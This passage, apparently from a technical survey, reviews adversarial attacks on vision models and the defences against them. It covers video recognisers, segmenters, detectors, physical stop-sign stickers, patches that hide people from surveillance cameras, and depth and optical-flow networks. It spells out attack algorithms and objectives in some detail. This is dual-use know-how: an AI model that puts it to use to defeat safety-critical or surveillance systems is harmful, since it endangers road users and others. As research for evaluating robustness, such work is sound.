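One defence is to look for frames that differ abruptly from their neighbours. Chen and colleagues considered a detector that compares the features of adjacent frames, and adapted their attack to evade it by adding a term that keeps the card's features close to those of the video's frames. With a small weight on this term, the feature distance fell almost to the normal distance between original frames, while the fooling rate declined gradually. They did not build the detector and measured only the feature distance, so they reported no detection or false alarm rates. False alarms could be a serious problem, since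 ordinary cuts between scenes and harmless end cards also produce abrupt changes.

### Perturbations computed on image models

Most of the attacks described so far rely on the target's weights. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked video models using only an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They passed each frame through the classifier and looked for a perturbation that minimised the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed features in one of its middle layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method needs no action label.

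They then tested the perturbed videos on six convolutional recognisers, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Perturbations made with a single image network, ResNet-101, fooled the recognisers on an average of 75% of Kinetics-400 videos and 62% of UCF101 videos. Using four image networks together raised the averages to 77.88% and 65.68%. Every recogniser had labelled all the test videos correctly before they were perturbed.

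The likely reason is that image and video networks compute similar features. All six targets extend ResNet designs in time. ResNet-101 was a much better source than AlexNet, an older image network with a different design, which averaged 58% on Kinetics-400. The result is therefore weak evidence about video models with a different structure.

This method computes a new perturbation for every video. Kim, Son and colleagues, in *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023), made a universal one from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Their pattern has 32 frames, and the optimiser minimises two kinds of similarity:

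1. The similarity between the features of a photograph and those of the same photograph with one frame of the pattern added.
2. The similarity between the features of that perturbed photograph and those of the same photograph with a neighbouring frame of the pattern added.

Minimising the second makes an image network treat consecutive frames as unrelated, although in a real video they are nearly identical. The attacker repeats the pattern until it covers the clip. Kim and colleagues found that shifting the pattern by up to eight frames hardly changed its success, so the attacker doesn't need to synchronise it with the video.

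At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack's success rate across six convolutional recognisers averaged 79.31% on Kinetics-400 and 51.96% on UCF101. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because any wrong label counted as a success and the models already mislabelled 28.6% of clean Kinetics videos and 9.6% of clean UCF101 videos. If the test set included those videos and they stayed mislabelled, the attack would have fooled the models on about 71% of the Kinetics videos and 47% of the UCF101 videos they had originally labelled correctly.

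The image-derived pattern's advantage over other universal perturbations is more certain, since any such inflation affects them all. The best universal perturbation computed on a video model (a SlowFast network) averaged 65.3% on the other five Kinetics recognisers, while the image-derived pattern averaged 79.6% on the same five.

| Attack | Frames altered | Highest reported success | Visibility | Model access | Physical feasibility |
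|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | First 1 to 8 of 40 | 100% with eight frames | Faint, but without a viewer test | White-box | Not shown |
| Flicker | All | 100% per video, 93% universal | Faint per video, obvious when universal | White-box, with some transfer | Shown with an LED bulb |
| End card | Two added frames | 95 to 100% | Card obvious, perturbation faint | White-box, with uneven transfer | Needs only an edited file |
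| Image-derived universal | All | 79% on Kinetics-400 | Without a viewer test | An image model only | Not shown |

### Transfer between video models

An attacker without the target's weights depends on transfer from another model, which the evidence suggests works best between related models. Pony and colleagues computed universal flicker patterns on three convolutional networks with the same 18-layer base. At the largest offset, each pattern fooled the network it was computed on for 77 to 90% of videos and the other two networks for 56 to 75%. The best random flicker reached 42 to 58%, so random flicker alone would achieve most of the apparent transfer.

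*ReToMe-VA* reports that perturbations from convolutional networks transferred very poorly to transformers in its tests. But an attacker may not need to transfer between architectures, because many developers adapt a public video transformer to their own task, and the attacker can download the same starting model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) tested this with VideoMAE, one such transformer, without using the target's task or training data. The target, AdaTAD, is an adapted VideoMAE that finds when actions begin and end in a longer video. The attack cut its score from 53.17% to 3.05%, while the best earlier attack cut it to 14.17%.

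This is strong evidence that adapting a public model does not hide its weaknesses. But it concerns locating actions in time, and a recogniser that only labels a clip might behave differently. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) reports that perturbations from image-based models also transfer to models that answer questions about videos.

### Attacks on skeletons

Some action recognisers take joint coordinates instead of pixels. A separate model, the pose estimator, first locates a person's joints in each frame. With 25 joints in three dimensions, a frame has 75 values instead of 150,528. The gradient methods still apply, but bounding the change to each value is no longer enough to keep it plausible. Moving the wrist 3 cm outward along a 25 cm forearm stretches the forearm to 28 cm, which a simple check would catch. Rotating the forearm by 7 degrees also moves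 the wrist about 3 cm but keeps the forearm's length. An attacker should therefore change joint angles or penalise changes in bone length, and should also penalise jerky motion. The attacker must either alter the coordinates after pose estimation or fool the pose estimator through the video. An end card with no person in it would give the recogniser no skeleton, and flickering light would matter only if it shifted the estimated joints.

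### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues also tested temporal shuffling, which undid most one-frame attacks on I3D, against perturbations that cover the whole clip. For I3D, the defense takes each run of four frames from a random position up to three frames away. Shuffling does little harm to a clean video, but it moves each part of the perturbation away from the position the attacker computed it for.

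The table gives accuracy without and with shuffling, on clips that all four models originally labelled correctly. I-FGSM perturbs every frame with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | Clean | I-FGSM | Flicker | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 100 → 97.7% | 0.3 → 94.1% | 29.3 → 82.8% | 5.5 → 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 100 → 95.9% | 2.3 → 89.1% | 36.1 → 80.4% | 7.9 → 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 100 → 88.1% | 8.3 → 70.3% | 31.9 → 71.2% | 13.2 → 74.3% |
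| X3D | 100 → 90.8% | 1.8 → 37.6% | 36.7 → 73.3% | 9.2 → 52.2% |

The adaptive attack was expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random versions of the defence. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it failed against shuffling because there are too many possible frame orders to cover. EOT did cut I3D's accuracy from 60.1% to 31.1% under a different defence, which removes noise from the frames. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can always ignore it and run I-FGSM, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as I-FGSM. Because EOT did worse on all four models, these results do not show that shuffling withstands a strong adaptive attack.

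In the same study, Hwang and colleagues also computed perturbations that were identical in every frame, which reduced the undefended models' accuracy to between 8 and 28%. Shuffling the frames does not change such a perturbation, because every frame carries the same pattern. It might be less effective on reordered frames, and they did not test it against shuffling, but an attacker could compensate by computing it on shuffled clips.

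Shuffling did much worse in a newer benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, where average accuracy under I-FGSM was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% with no defence. The attack budget was 8/255, twice that of the earlier study, and the models included transformers. The benchmark is also designed to let attacks query the defended model where possible, although the results don't show which defences were attacked this way. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Testing the original four models at both budgets, with and without an adaptive attack, would show which one matters.

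Other simple defences did little better. Rotating the frames gave the highest accuracy under I-FGSM, 14.0%. Under another of the benchmark's attacks, rotation raised accuracy from 9.2% to 58.0%, so how effective a defence looks can depend on the attack chosen.

The benchmark also includes a temporal median filter, which replaces each pixel with its median value across neighbouring frames. Accuracy under I-FGSM was 3.8% with the filter, lower than with no defence, presumably because I-FGSM alters every frame and leaves no clean values to restore. The filter suits the one-frame attack much better. If a still pixel has the values 120, 136 and 120 in three consecutive frames, the median is 120 and the perturbation disappears. Moving objects would weaken the defence, and an attacker who knew about the filter could alter two neighbouring frames instead of one, which the benchmark did not test.

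### Adversarial training and newer models

Adversarial training has outlasted most other defences for image classifiers because it does not depend on hiding the gradient or disrupting the perturbation. It takes a lot of compute for video, since a 32-frame clip has 32 times as many values as one image of the same resolution, and each step of a PGD attack during training requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

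*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses a one-step attack and training clips whose frequency content has been varied. According to the paper, this speeds up adversarial training by nearly 490% and makes both convolutional networks and transformers more robust on UCF101 and HMDB51. The one-step attack is a reason for caution, because image classifiers trained on FGSM examples can fail at larger perturbation budgets. An adaptive attack on this defence can simply be a strong white-box attack with many steps on the trained model. The gains on two small datasets also do not show whether the method works at the scale of Kinetics-400.

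Without such training, current video models remain easy to fool with white-box access. Plinskiy and colleagues report average attack success rates for 19 models, ranging from 49.5 to 76.9% of the videos a model originally classified correctly. These averages include attacks that barely work. In the defence tests, I-FGSM alone succeeded 93% of the time on undefended models. High accuracy on clean videos offered no protection. UniFormerV2, the most accurate model at 86.7%, lost 68.9% of its correct predictions. TAdaFormer, a transformer that adapts how it combines frames to each video, was the most resistant, with 40.4% accuracy under attack. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that this adaptation makes the model harder to manipulate, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

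## Can perturbations fool models that find and outline objects?

An image classifier or action recogniser makes one prediction per input, so an attacker needs to change only that prediction. Segmentation and detection models make many predictions per image. A segmentation model (segmenter) assigns a class to every pixel, dividing a street scene into road, cars and sky. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. An attacker who wants such a model to fail completely needs one perturbation that makes all these predictions wrong.

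Very small perturbations can fool segmentation models. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a normally trained segmenter that labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. With a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the attack cut its accuracy to 4.9%.

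### Attacking every pixel and every box

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the first systematic attack on both segmentation and detection. DAG is based on the observation that both kinds of model solve many small classification problems on one image. The attack treats each pixel as a separate target in segmentation, and does the same in detection with proposals, which are boxes that might contain an object. The study's detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes with one network and classifies them with another.

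DAG works as follows:

1. Choose the targets and note the correct class of each.
2. Assign each target a wrong class. DAG pairs the classes at random for each image, so it might push every dog pixel towards "train".
3. For each target the model still classifies correctly, subtract the score of the wrong class from the score of the correct class. Add up the differences.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image, scale it so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and move the image in the direction that lowers the sum.
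5. Run the model again, drop the targets it now gets wrong, and return to step 3. Stop when no targets remain, or after 200 rounds for segmentation and 150 for detection.

In symbols, each round lowers

L = Σₙ [f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ)]

where f(X, tₙ, c) is the model's score for class c on target tₙ, lₙ is the correct class and l′ₙ the assigned wrong one. The sum runs only over targets that the model still gets right. If a pixel scores 7 for "dog" and 2 for "train", it adds 5 to the sum. It drops out as soon as any wrong class scores highest.

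Unlike I-FGSM, DAG has no fixed budget, so the size of the perturbation depends on the number of rounds. The average number of rounds ranged from 32 to 54 across the four networks for which Xie and colleagues report it. Each round can change a value by at most 0.5, so 54 rounds can change it by at most 27. The typical change was much smaller, with a root-mean-square of less than one level per pixel.

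Detection adds a difficulty because the proposed boxes depend on the image. When the attacker alters the image, the first network proposes different boxes, and the second network may classify those correctly even if the attack fooled it on every original box. Attacking every possible box is infeasible because a 500-by-375 photograph has 187,500 pixels but about 8.8 billion possible boxes.

DAG instead attacks so many overlapping proposals that any new box is likely to lie within a few pixels of one the model already misclassifies. Faster R-CNN normally discards a proposal if its overlap with a better one exceeds a limit. This overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. DAG raises the limit from 0.70 to 0.90, which increases the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. It then keeps only those that overlap a real object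 with an IoU above 0.1 and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1. The attack grew stronger as the proposals became denser.

The table shows IoU averaged over classes (mIoU) for segmentation and mean average precision for detection. The last column shows results after Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern.

| Model | Task | Clean | Attacked | Shuffled perturbation |
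|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN with AlexNet | Segmentation | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
| FCN with VGG | Segmentation | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| Faster R-CNN with ZFNet | Detection | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG | Detection | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |

These models extract features with a backbone, which is an image classifier such as AlexNet, VGG or ZFNet. Perturbations computed on one model worked well on another only if the two had the same backbone. Those computed on the ZFNet detector cut the score of a ZFNet detector trained on more data from 61.07% to 22.15%, but cut the VGG detector's score only from 69.14% to 66.01%. Sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a task. On a smaller set of images, perturbations from the VGG segmenter lowered the VGG detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33%, while those from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63%.

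An attacker who doesn't know the target's backbone can add together perturbations from several models. R-FCN, a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, scores 78.06% when it isn't attacked. A perturbation from a ZFNet detector lowers the score to 74.68%, one from a VGG detector lowers it to 72.78%, and the sum of the two lowers it to 67.25%. R-FCN keeps most of its accuracy even under the combined attack.

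### Why weak attacks make segmenters look robust

Undefended segmenters are easy to fool, but it is hard to measure how well a defended one resists because the standard attack, PGD, puts much of its effort into pixels that are already wrong. PGD normally raises the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses. Each pixel's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that class's raw score is p − 1. The derivative is −0.1 for a correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 and −0.99 for a wrong one with p = 0.01. Other things being equal, the wrong pixel influences the perturbation about ten times as much, although making it more wrong doesn't help the attacker.

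DAG avoids this by ignoring the pixels it has already fooled. But Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, point out that an ignored pixel can become correct again as the perturbation changes. Their attack weights the two groups instead:

loss = (1 − λ) × (loss of correct pixels) + λ × (loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the eleventh and 0.475 at the last. The attack therefore starts with the pixels that the model still classifies correctly and ends by treating correct and misclassified pixels almost equally, which keeps the misclassified pixels from becoming correct again.

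Running PGD for more steps also showed that two defences were weaker than a 10-step attack suggested. DDC-AT, an earlier form of adversarial training for segmentation, had a clean mIoU of 75.89% on PASCAL VOC. At a budget of 8/255, its mIoU fell to 28.46% after 10 steps of PGD, 19.03% after 20 and 10.51% after 100. The mIoU of a segmenter trained against three-step PGD on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, fell from 28.79% after 10 steps to 3.95% after 100.

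Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD for adversarial training. With three attack steps per training image, it raised the Cityscapes model's score under 100-step PGD from 3.95% to 13.04%. With seven steps, it had almost no advantage over ordinary PGD (23.13% against 22.8%). In this comparison, taking more steps helped more than changing the loss.

SegPGD can itself overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues built a stronger test, SEA, from three attacks that give less weight to wrong pixels:

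- The first replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so thoroughly wrong pixels lose their influence.
- The second uses cross-entropy but leaves out wrong pixels.
- The third does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training data. This targets mIoU, in which a rare class counts as much as a common one.

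Each attack runs for 300 steps. Its budget starts at twice the permitted limit and shrinks to that limit, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck. SEA then takes the result that is worst for the model.

The choice of attack matters most at large budgets. Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD, another segmentation attack, on a segmenter they had adversarially trained at 4/255. At that budget, the three attacks left between 88.6% and 89.0% of pixels correct. At 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6%, SegPGD 45.3% and SEA 28.1%. SEA also reduced DDC-AT's accuracy to 0.2% at 2/255. Because SEA relies on gradients, it could still make a defence that hides them look stronger than it is.

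Adversarial training works for segmentation, but it takes either a lot of computation or a good starting point. Croce and colleagues started from an ImageNet classifier that already resisted perturbations. After 50 passes through the training data with two attack steps per image, their segmenter labelled 86.7% of pixels correctly at 4/255. Starting from an ordinary classifier, they got 2.6% with the same training and 86.5% after 300 passes.

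With five steps, the best-studied model kept 71.7% pixel accuracy at 8/255, compared with 92.7% on clean images, but its mIoU was only 34.6%. Pixel accuracy can stay high while a model loses small or rare objects, so it overstates how well a segmenter withstands an attack. On ADE20K, a harder collection of scenes, the mIoU of a model trained the same way fell from 31.7% on clean images to 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255.

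### The dispute over printed stop signs

All these attacks edit an image file. To mislead a car, an attacker would usually have to alter an object on the road, which the car's camera films from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the changes in distance and angle defeat the attack. They perturbed photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which is roughly like viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. They then ran YOLO, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, on the new photographs.

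They computed perturbations for 100 signs using YOLO and for another 30 using a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

| Method | On YOLO, 0.5 m | On YOLO, 1.5 m | On classifier, 0.5 m | On classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 65% | 28% | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 47% | 7% |
| I-FGSM | 29% | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser | 34% | 33% | 67% | 34% |

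The perturbations computed on YOLO did clear damage at 0.5 metres and none at 1.5 metres. Their patterns were finely detailed, and from farther away each camera pixel averages a larger area of the print. If neighbouring spots are 51 levels too bright and 51 levels too dark, they cancel out in the average.

Coarse patterns survive this averaging better, as the classifier results show. FGSM made a coarser pattern in those tests, which cut detection at 1.5 metres from 30% to 7%, or from nine signs to two. Lu and colleagues conclude that a perturbation works best at one distance and loses its effect at others. The evidence is thin, with only 30 signs, but it already suggested that an attacker could choose a pattern to suit the distance.

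They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real stop sign, to an actual sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. It labelled one a "sports ball" for two frames, which Lu and colleagues attributed to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They suggest that a car could take a majority vote over many frames. But nobody had designed these perturbations to work from several viewpoints, and the attack on YOLO needlessly targeted parts of its output that had nothing to do with stop signs, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

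A second paper from the same group, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested stop signs that other researchers had made to fool a classifier from several viewpoints. It reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected them. The other researchers had cropped each video frame to the sign before classifying it, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the frame. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) likewise suggests that cropping is a poor substitute for the way a detector selects its boxes. The stop-sign paper concluded that, to fool a detector, a pattern would have to work despite changes in scale, angle, lighting and box position, and that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist".

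The makers of the stop signs soon replied with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which presented printed signs and stickers designed to fool YOLO. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) developed the method. The key change was to optimise the pattern over many simulated views. At each step, the attacker places the pattern in scenes at different distances and angles, computes the gradient for each view and uses the average to update the pattern. Changes that help from one viewpoint but hurt from others tend to cancel out. The resulting posters and stickers made the detector miss a stop sign across a range of distances, positions and perspectives. Other stickers, inconspicuous to people, made it detect a stop sign that wasn't there.

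*ShapeShifter* (2018) applied the same idea to Faster R-CNN. Its perturbations are so large that a person would probably notice them, but would still recognise the stop sign. The attack gives up invisibility to work on a physical object.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes later driving tests on real roads, in which perturbed stop signs consistently fooled Faster R-CNN and markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. Following a lane is a different task from finding objects, but these results refute the claim that changing viewpoints make physical attacks impossible. They do not show how often an attack would cause an accident, which also depends on the car's other sensors and on how it combines frames.

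Another objection is that attackers may not need this attack, even if it works. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Cars must already cope with missing signs, so their designers need controls that remain safe when detection fails. This is a good reason not to judge road safety by stop-sign attacks alone. The objection applies less well to the stickers that make a model detect a sign that isn't there, because passers-by would notice a real sign in the wrong place but might ignore a sticker.

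### Patches that hide people

People are harder to hide than flat signs because they move and bend. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed patch that hides the person holding it from a YOLO detector. The attacker optimises one pattern over many photographs of people, so the patch does not depend on a particular person or scene.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give a general form of the problem:

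minimise E[C(A(x, δ, t))] + λ·TV(δ)

A(x, δ, t) is photograph x with patch δ added after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or change of size. C is the detector's confidence that the person is there, and E is the average over photographs and transformations. TV, the total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so the second term favours smooth patches. The amicable version of the method would instead raise the confidence to make an object easier to detect.

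Zheng and colleagues also tested printed patches with a phone camera. They collected 540 frames, photographing 30 types at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from angles of −90 to 90 degrees and under five levels of light. The patches worked best at close range and in dim light. Average precision for people rose from 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. Lu and colleagues were right that distance weakens a printed attack, but a well-designed patch can still considerably reduce a detector's precision at close range.

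Other printed patches have succeeded much less often. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) used APRICOT, a collection of about a thousand photographs of 60 kinds of printed patch. Against an undefended detector, the patches achieved their intended result only 7.97% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the phone test, because these were targeted attacks, which are harder than hiding an object.

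### How well do patch defences work?

Most defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Segment and Complete (SAC), for example, uses a segmentation network to produce a mask of the patch's pixels, then fills gaps in the mask. If the patch is a square of known size, SAC covers every square of that size that differs from the mask by less than a set number of pixels. As long as the mask is close enough to the true patch, one of these squares must be the patch itself, so SAC covers it completely. An attacker can still break this guarantee by fooling the segmentation network badly enough.

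Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94 types of patch and 94,000 images from two public collections. The attackers had white-box access to the detector but did not take the defence into account. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.74%. The table gives the results for nine defences that have no mathematical guarantee, including their results against attackers who did take the defence into account.

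| Defence | Method | Mean precision | Lowest precision | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Finds pixels unlike those of clean images | 76.53% | 55.79% | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Finds regions whose content does not fit | 76.12% | 40.99% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches with a separate model | 75.94% | 46.93% | Affected |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.58% | 29.55% | Fails more easily |
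| Adyolo | Adds "patch" to the detector's classes | 63.12% | 26.59% | Affected |
| SAC | Segments and covers the patch | 60.88% | 20.62% | Fails easily |
| Jedi | Finds areas of unusually high entropy | 58.85% | 18.96% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Finds unusually strong features | 56.71% | 6.43% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Uses a random image-generating process | 56.23% | 11.98% | Less affected than NutNet |

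NutNet has the best mean and the best worst case. PAD's mean is almost as high, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. PAD also did worse than many other defences in the phone test because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. NAPGuard located patches best but NutNet protected the detectors better, so finding the patch accurately is evidently not enough.

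Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, seem harder for the defences to remove, but they did less damage in this test. SAC, for instance, did not improve detectors' scores under one such attack, GNAP. Detectors without any defence still scored 73.48% under GNAP, compared with 36.57% under T-SEA, whose patches look less natural. The best defence raised these scores to 83.15% and 79.21%.

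Results under adaptive attack deserve the most weight but are the least certain. Liu and colleagues reported that SAC was robust even to strong adaptive attacks, but four years later Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and they attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Many defences for image classifiers seemed robust because of the same obstacles, then failed once attackers found a way round them. The case for Jedi and Zmask is somewhat better, because a patch that avoids high entropy or strong features to evade them also becomes a weaker attack.

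Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, covering a different side each time. If the line doesn't cross the patch, one of these runs hides the patch completely, and the detector may still recognise the object from the part that remains visible. The guarantee assumes a single patch, and ensures only that the output includes a box of the right class covering at least part of the object.

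An earlier certified defence, DetectorGuard, could guarantee detection for only about 30% of objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% in the larger COCO dataset, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report guarantees for two to six times as many objects, with a drop of about one percentage point in performance on clean images.

In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet scored 87.42% and ObjectSeeker 69.16% against a single T-SEA patch on the YOLOv3 detector. That attack targeted neither defence. A better attack could lower NutNet's score by any amount, but ObjectSeeker would still detect every object covered by its proof.

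## Can perturbations fool models that output measurements or images?

Segmenters and detectors make many predictions, but each is a choice from a fixed list, and an attack succeeds when it changes that choice. Other models output measurements or images, such as a depth estimator that gives a distance for every pixel, or the software that turns an MRI scanner's readings into a picture. Almost any change to the input shifts these outputs slightly, so an attack succeeds only when a small change causes a disproportionately large error.

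### Amplification

A simple ratio expresses this:

amplification = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The numerator is the size of the change in the output, and the denominator is the size of the perturbation. When both are images, the root-mean-square (RMS) difference per pixel value is a convenient measure of size because it does not depend on the number of pixels.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a perturbation budget of 8/255 to attack EDSR, a network that makes a picture four times as wide and high. On a small test set, the PSNR was 41.37 dB between the original and perturbed inputs, and 17.05 dB between the two outputs. An RMS difference of e levels on the 0 to 255 scale gives a PSNR of 20 log₁₀(255/e), so the inputs differed by about 2.2 levels and the outputs by about 35.8, an amplification of roughly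 16. Bicubic interpolation, an older method that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, did not amplify the perturbation in this way.

A depth estimator takes in pixel values and outputs metres, so its amplification ratio has a unit and cannot be compared with EDSR's. A high ratio can also be correct, because an accurate model has to amplify the difference between two nearly identical inputs if their right answers are very different. A fair test should therefore compare the ratio with that for random noise, or with that of another method on the same problem.

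### Distances from a single photograph

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, chose a target depth map, then searched for a perturbation that would make a network output it. Their loss is the difference between the predicted and target depths, divided by the target depth. They minimized it with 500 steps of gradient descent and clipped the perturbation to keep it within the size limit. They also tried DAG, the attack on segmenters and detectors, but it overshot the target depths. In segmentation, pushing a pixel away from its correct class makes the wrong classes more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Distances have no such constraint, so pushing a prediction away from the correct distance can move it past the target.

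The main tests used Monodepth2, a network for driving scenes, on 200 images taken from a car. The largest perturbation allowed was 0.02, presumably on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 5 levels out of 255. At that limit, the attack could make the whole scene appear 10% nearer or farther, to within about 0.5% of the target. A car 20 metres away would seem to be 22 metres away. For a 45% change, the average error was still below 2%, but the results varied more between scenes. In a test with 28 people, each person identified on average one of the 20 perturbed images.

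With a budget of 0.002, the prediction moved roughly 70% of the way to a 10% target, ending within about 3% of it. But 0.002 is only half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, so rounding would remove or enlarge much of this perturbation if the picture were saved as an ordinary image file. The result probably holds only for an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the network.

The attack could also erase a single car or pedestrian from the depth map. Wong and colleagues made the target depth map by filling the object's area with depths interpolated from its outline. Most of the perturbation fell on the object, but a perturbation confined to the rest of the image still removed parts of the object. The network evidently uses the surroundings to estimate an object's distance. Wong and colleagues ask whether a billboard could hide a car, but they did not test a perturbation as small as a billboard.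 They show examples of erased people and vehicles but give no success rate.

Some targets were much harder to reach. When the attack tried to shift only one type of object by 10%, the error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but about 6% for people and traffic signs, so people moved less than half the intended amount. When it tried to turn an outdoor depth map upside down, the error was about 15%. Monodepth2 has learned that near things are usually at the bottom of a driving scene, and it predicted this even for upside-down photographs. A network for indoor scenes, where layouts vary more, was easier to fool in this way.

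Wong and colleagues consider the attack harmless outside the laboratory because the perturbation for each frame took about 12 seconds to compute and did not transfer between networks. The lack of transfer is the stronger reason, since speed depends on the attacker's hardware. However, one perturbation computed on both Monodepth and Monodepth2 fooled both as well as separate ones did. Simple defences helped only partly. With perturbations limited to 0.02, blurring the perturbed image left the prediction about 3% from a 10% target, and adversarial training left it about 5% away. The attack did not account for the blur, and one that did would probably do better.

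### Motion between two frames

Optical flow is the estimated movement of every pixel from one video frame to the next. The usual measure of its accuracy is the end-point error, the average distance in pixels between each pixel's predicted and true positions in the second frame.

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted a small round patch at the same place in both frames, like a sticker on a car's windscreen. They optimised it to reverse the direction of the predicted motion. For FlowNetC, an early flow network, a patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled the error from 14.56 to 29.07 pixels, and one covering 2.1% raised it to 82.41. The errors extended far beyond the patch. A printed patch also disrupted FlowNetC's predictions in a real scene, and covering the patch removed the effect.

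The patches barely affected other networks. PWC-Net's error rose only from 11.03 to 11.86 pixels with a patch covering 2.1% of the image. Two classical methods, which do not use these networks, were also almost unaffected, but Ranjan and colleagues tested them only with a patch computed on two networks. The test therefore shows that this patch did not transfer to the classical methods, but leaves open how they would perform against a patch designed for them.

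Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the encoder-decoder design, in which a network compresses the image into a small set of features and then expands them into a flow map, caused the vulnerability. But in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found that FlowNetS, which has this design, resists the patch fairly well. They also found that the earlier study had scaled the inputs of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently than in training. With the largest patch in its worst position, correcting the scaling reduced FlowNet2's error from 43.14 to 13.36 pixels, not far above its error of 10.07 without a patch. FlowNetC's error fell from 197.00 to 51.99 pixels, so it was still vulnerable.

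Unlike FlowNetS, FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares features from the first frame with features at nearby positions in the second to find where each point went. Repetitive patterns make these matches ambiguous. If stripes repeat every four pixels, shifts of 0, 4 and 8 pixels all match equally well. This is a form of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in judging motion through a small window. Each feature reaching FlowNetC's correlation layer covers only 31 by 31 pixels, so a feature inside a 102-pixel patch may contain nothing but the pattern. The corresponding area is 106 by 106 pixels in RAFT, a newer network, and 631 by 631 in PWC-Net.

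Schrodi and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of FlowNetC's internal signal with the signal it produces for a harmless patch of random noise. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error under attack from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels, but replacing the signal that bypasses the layer did not help. They then drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand, without optimisation. The table gives end-point errors in pixels for 102-pixel patches in the most damaging position.

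| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
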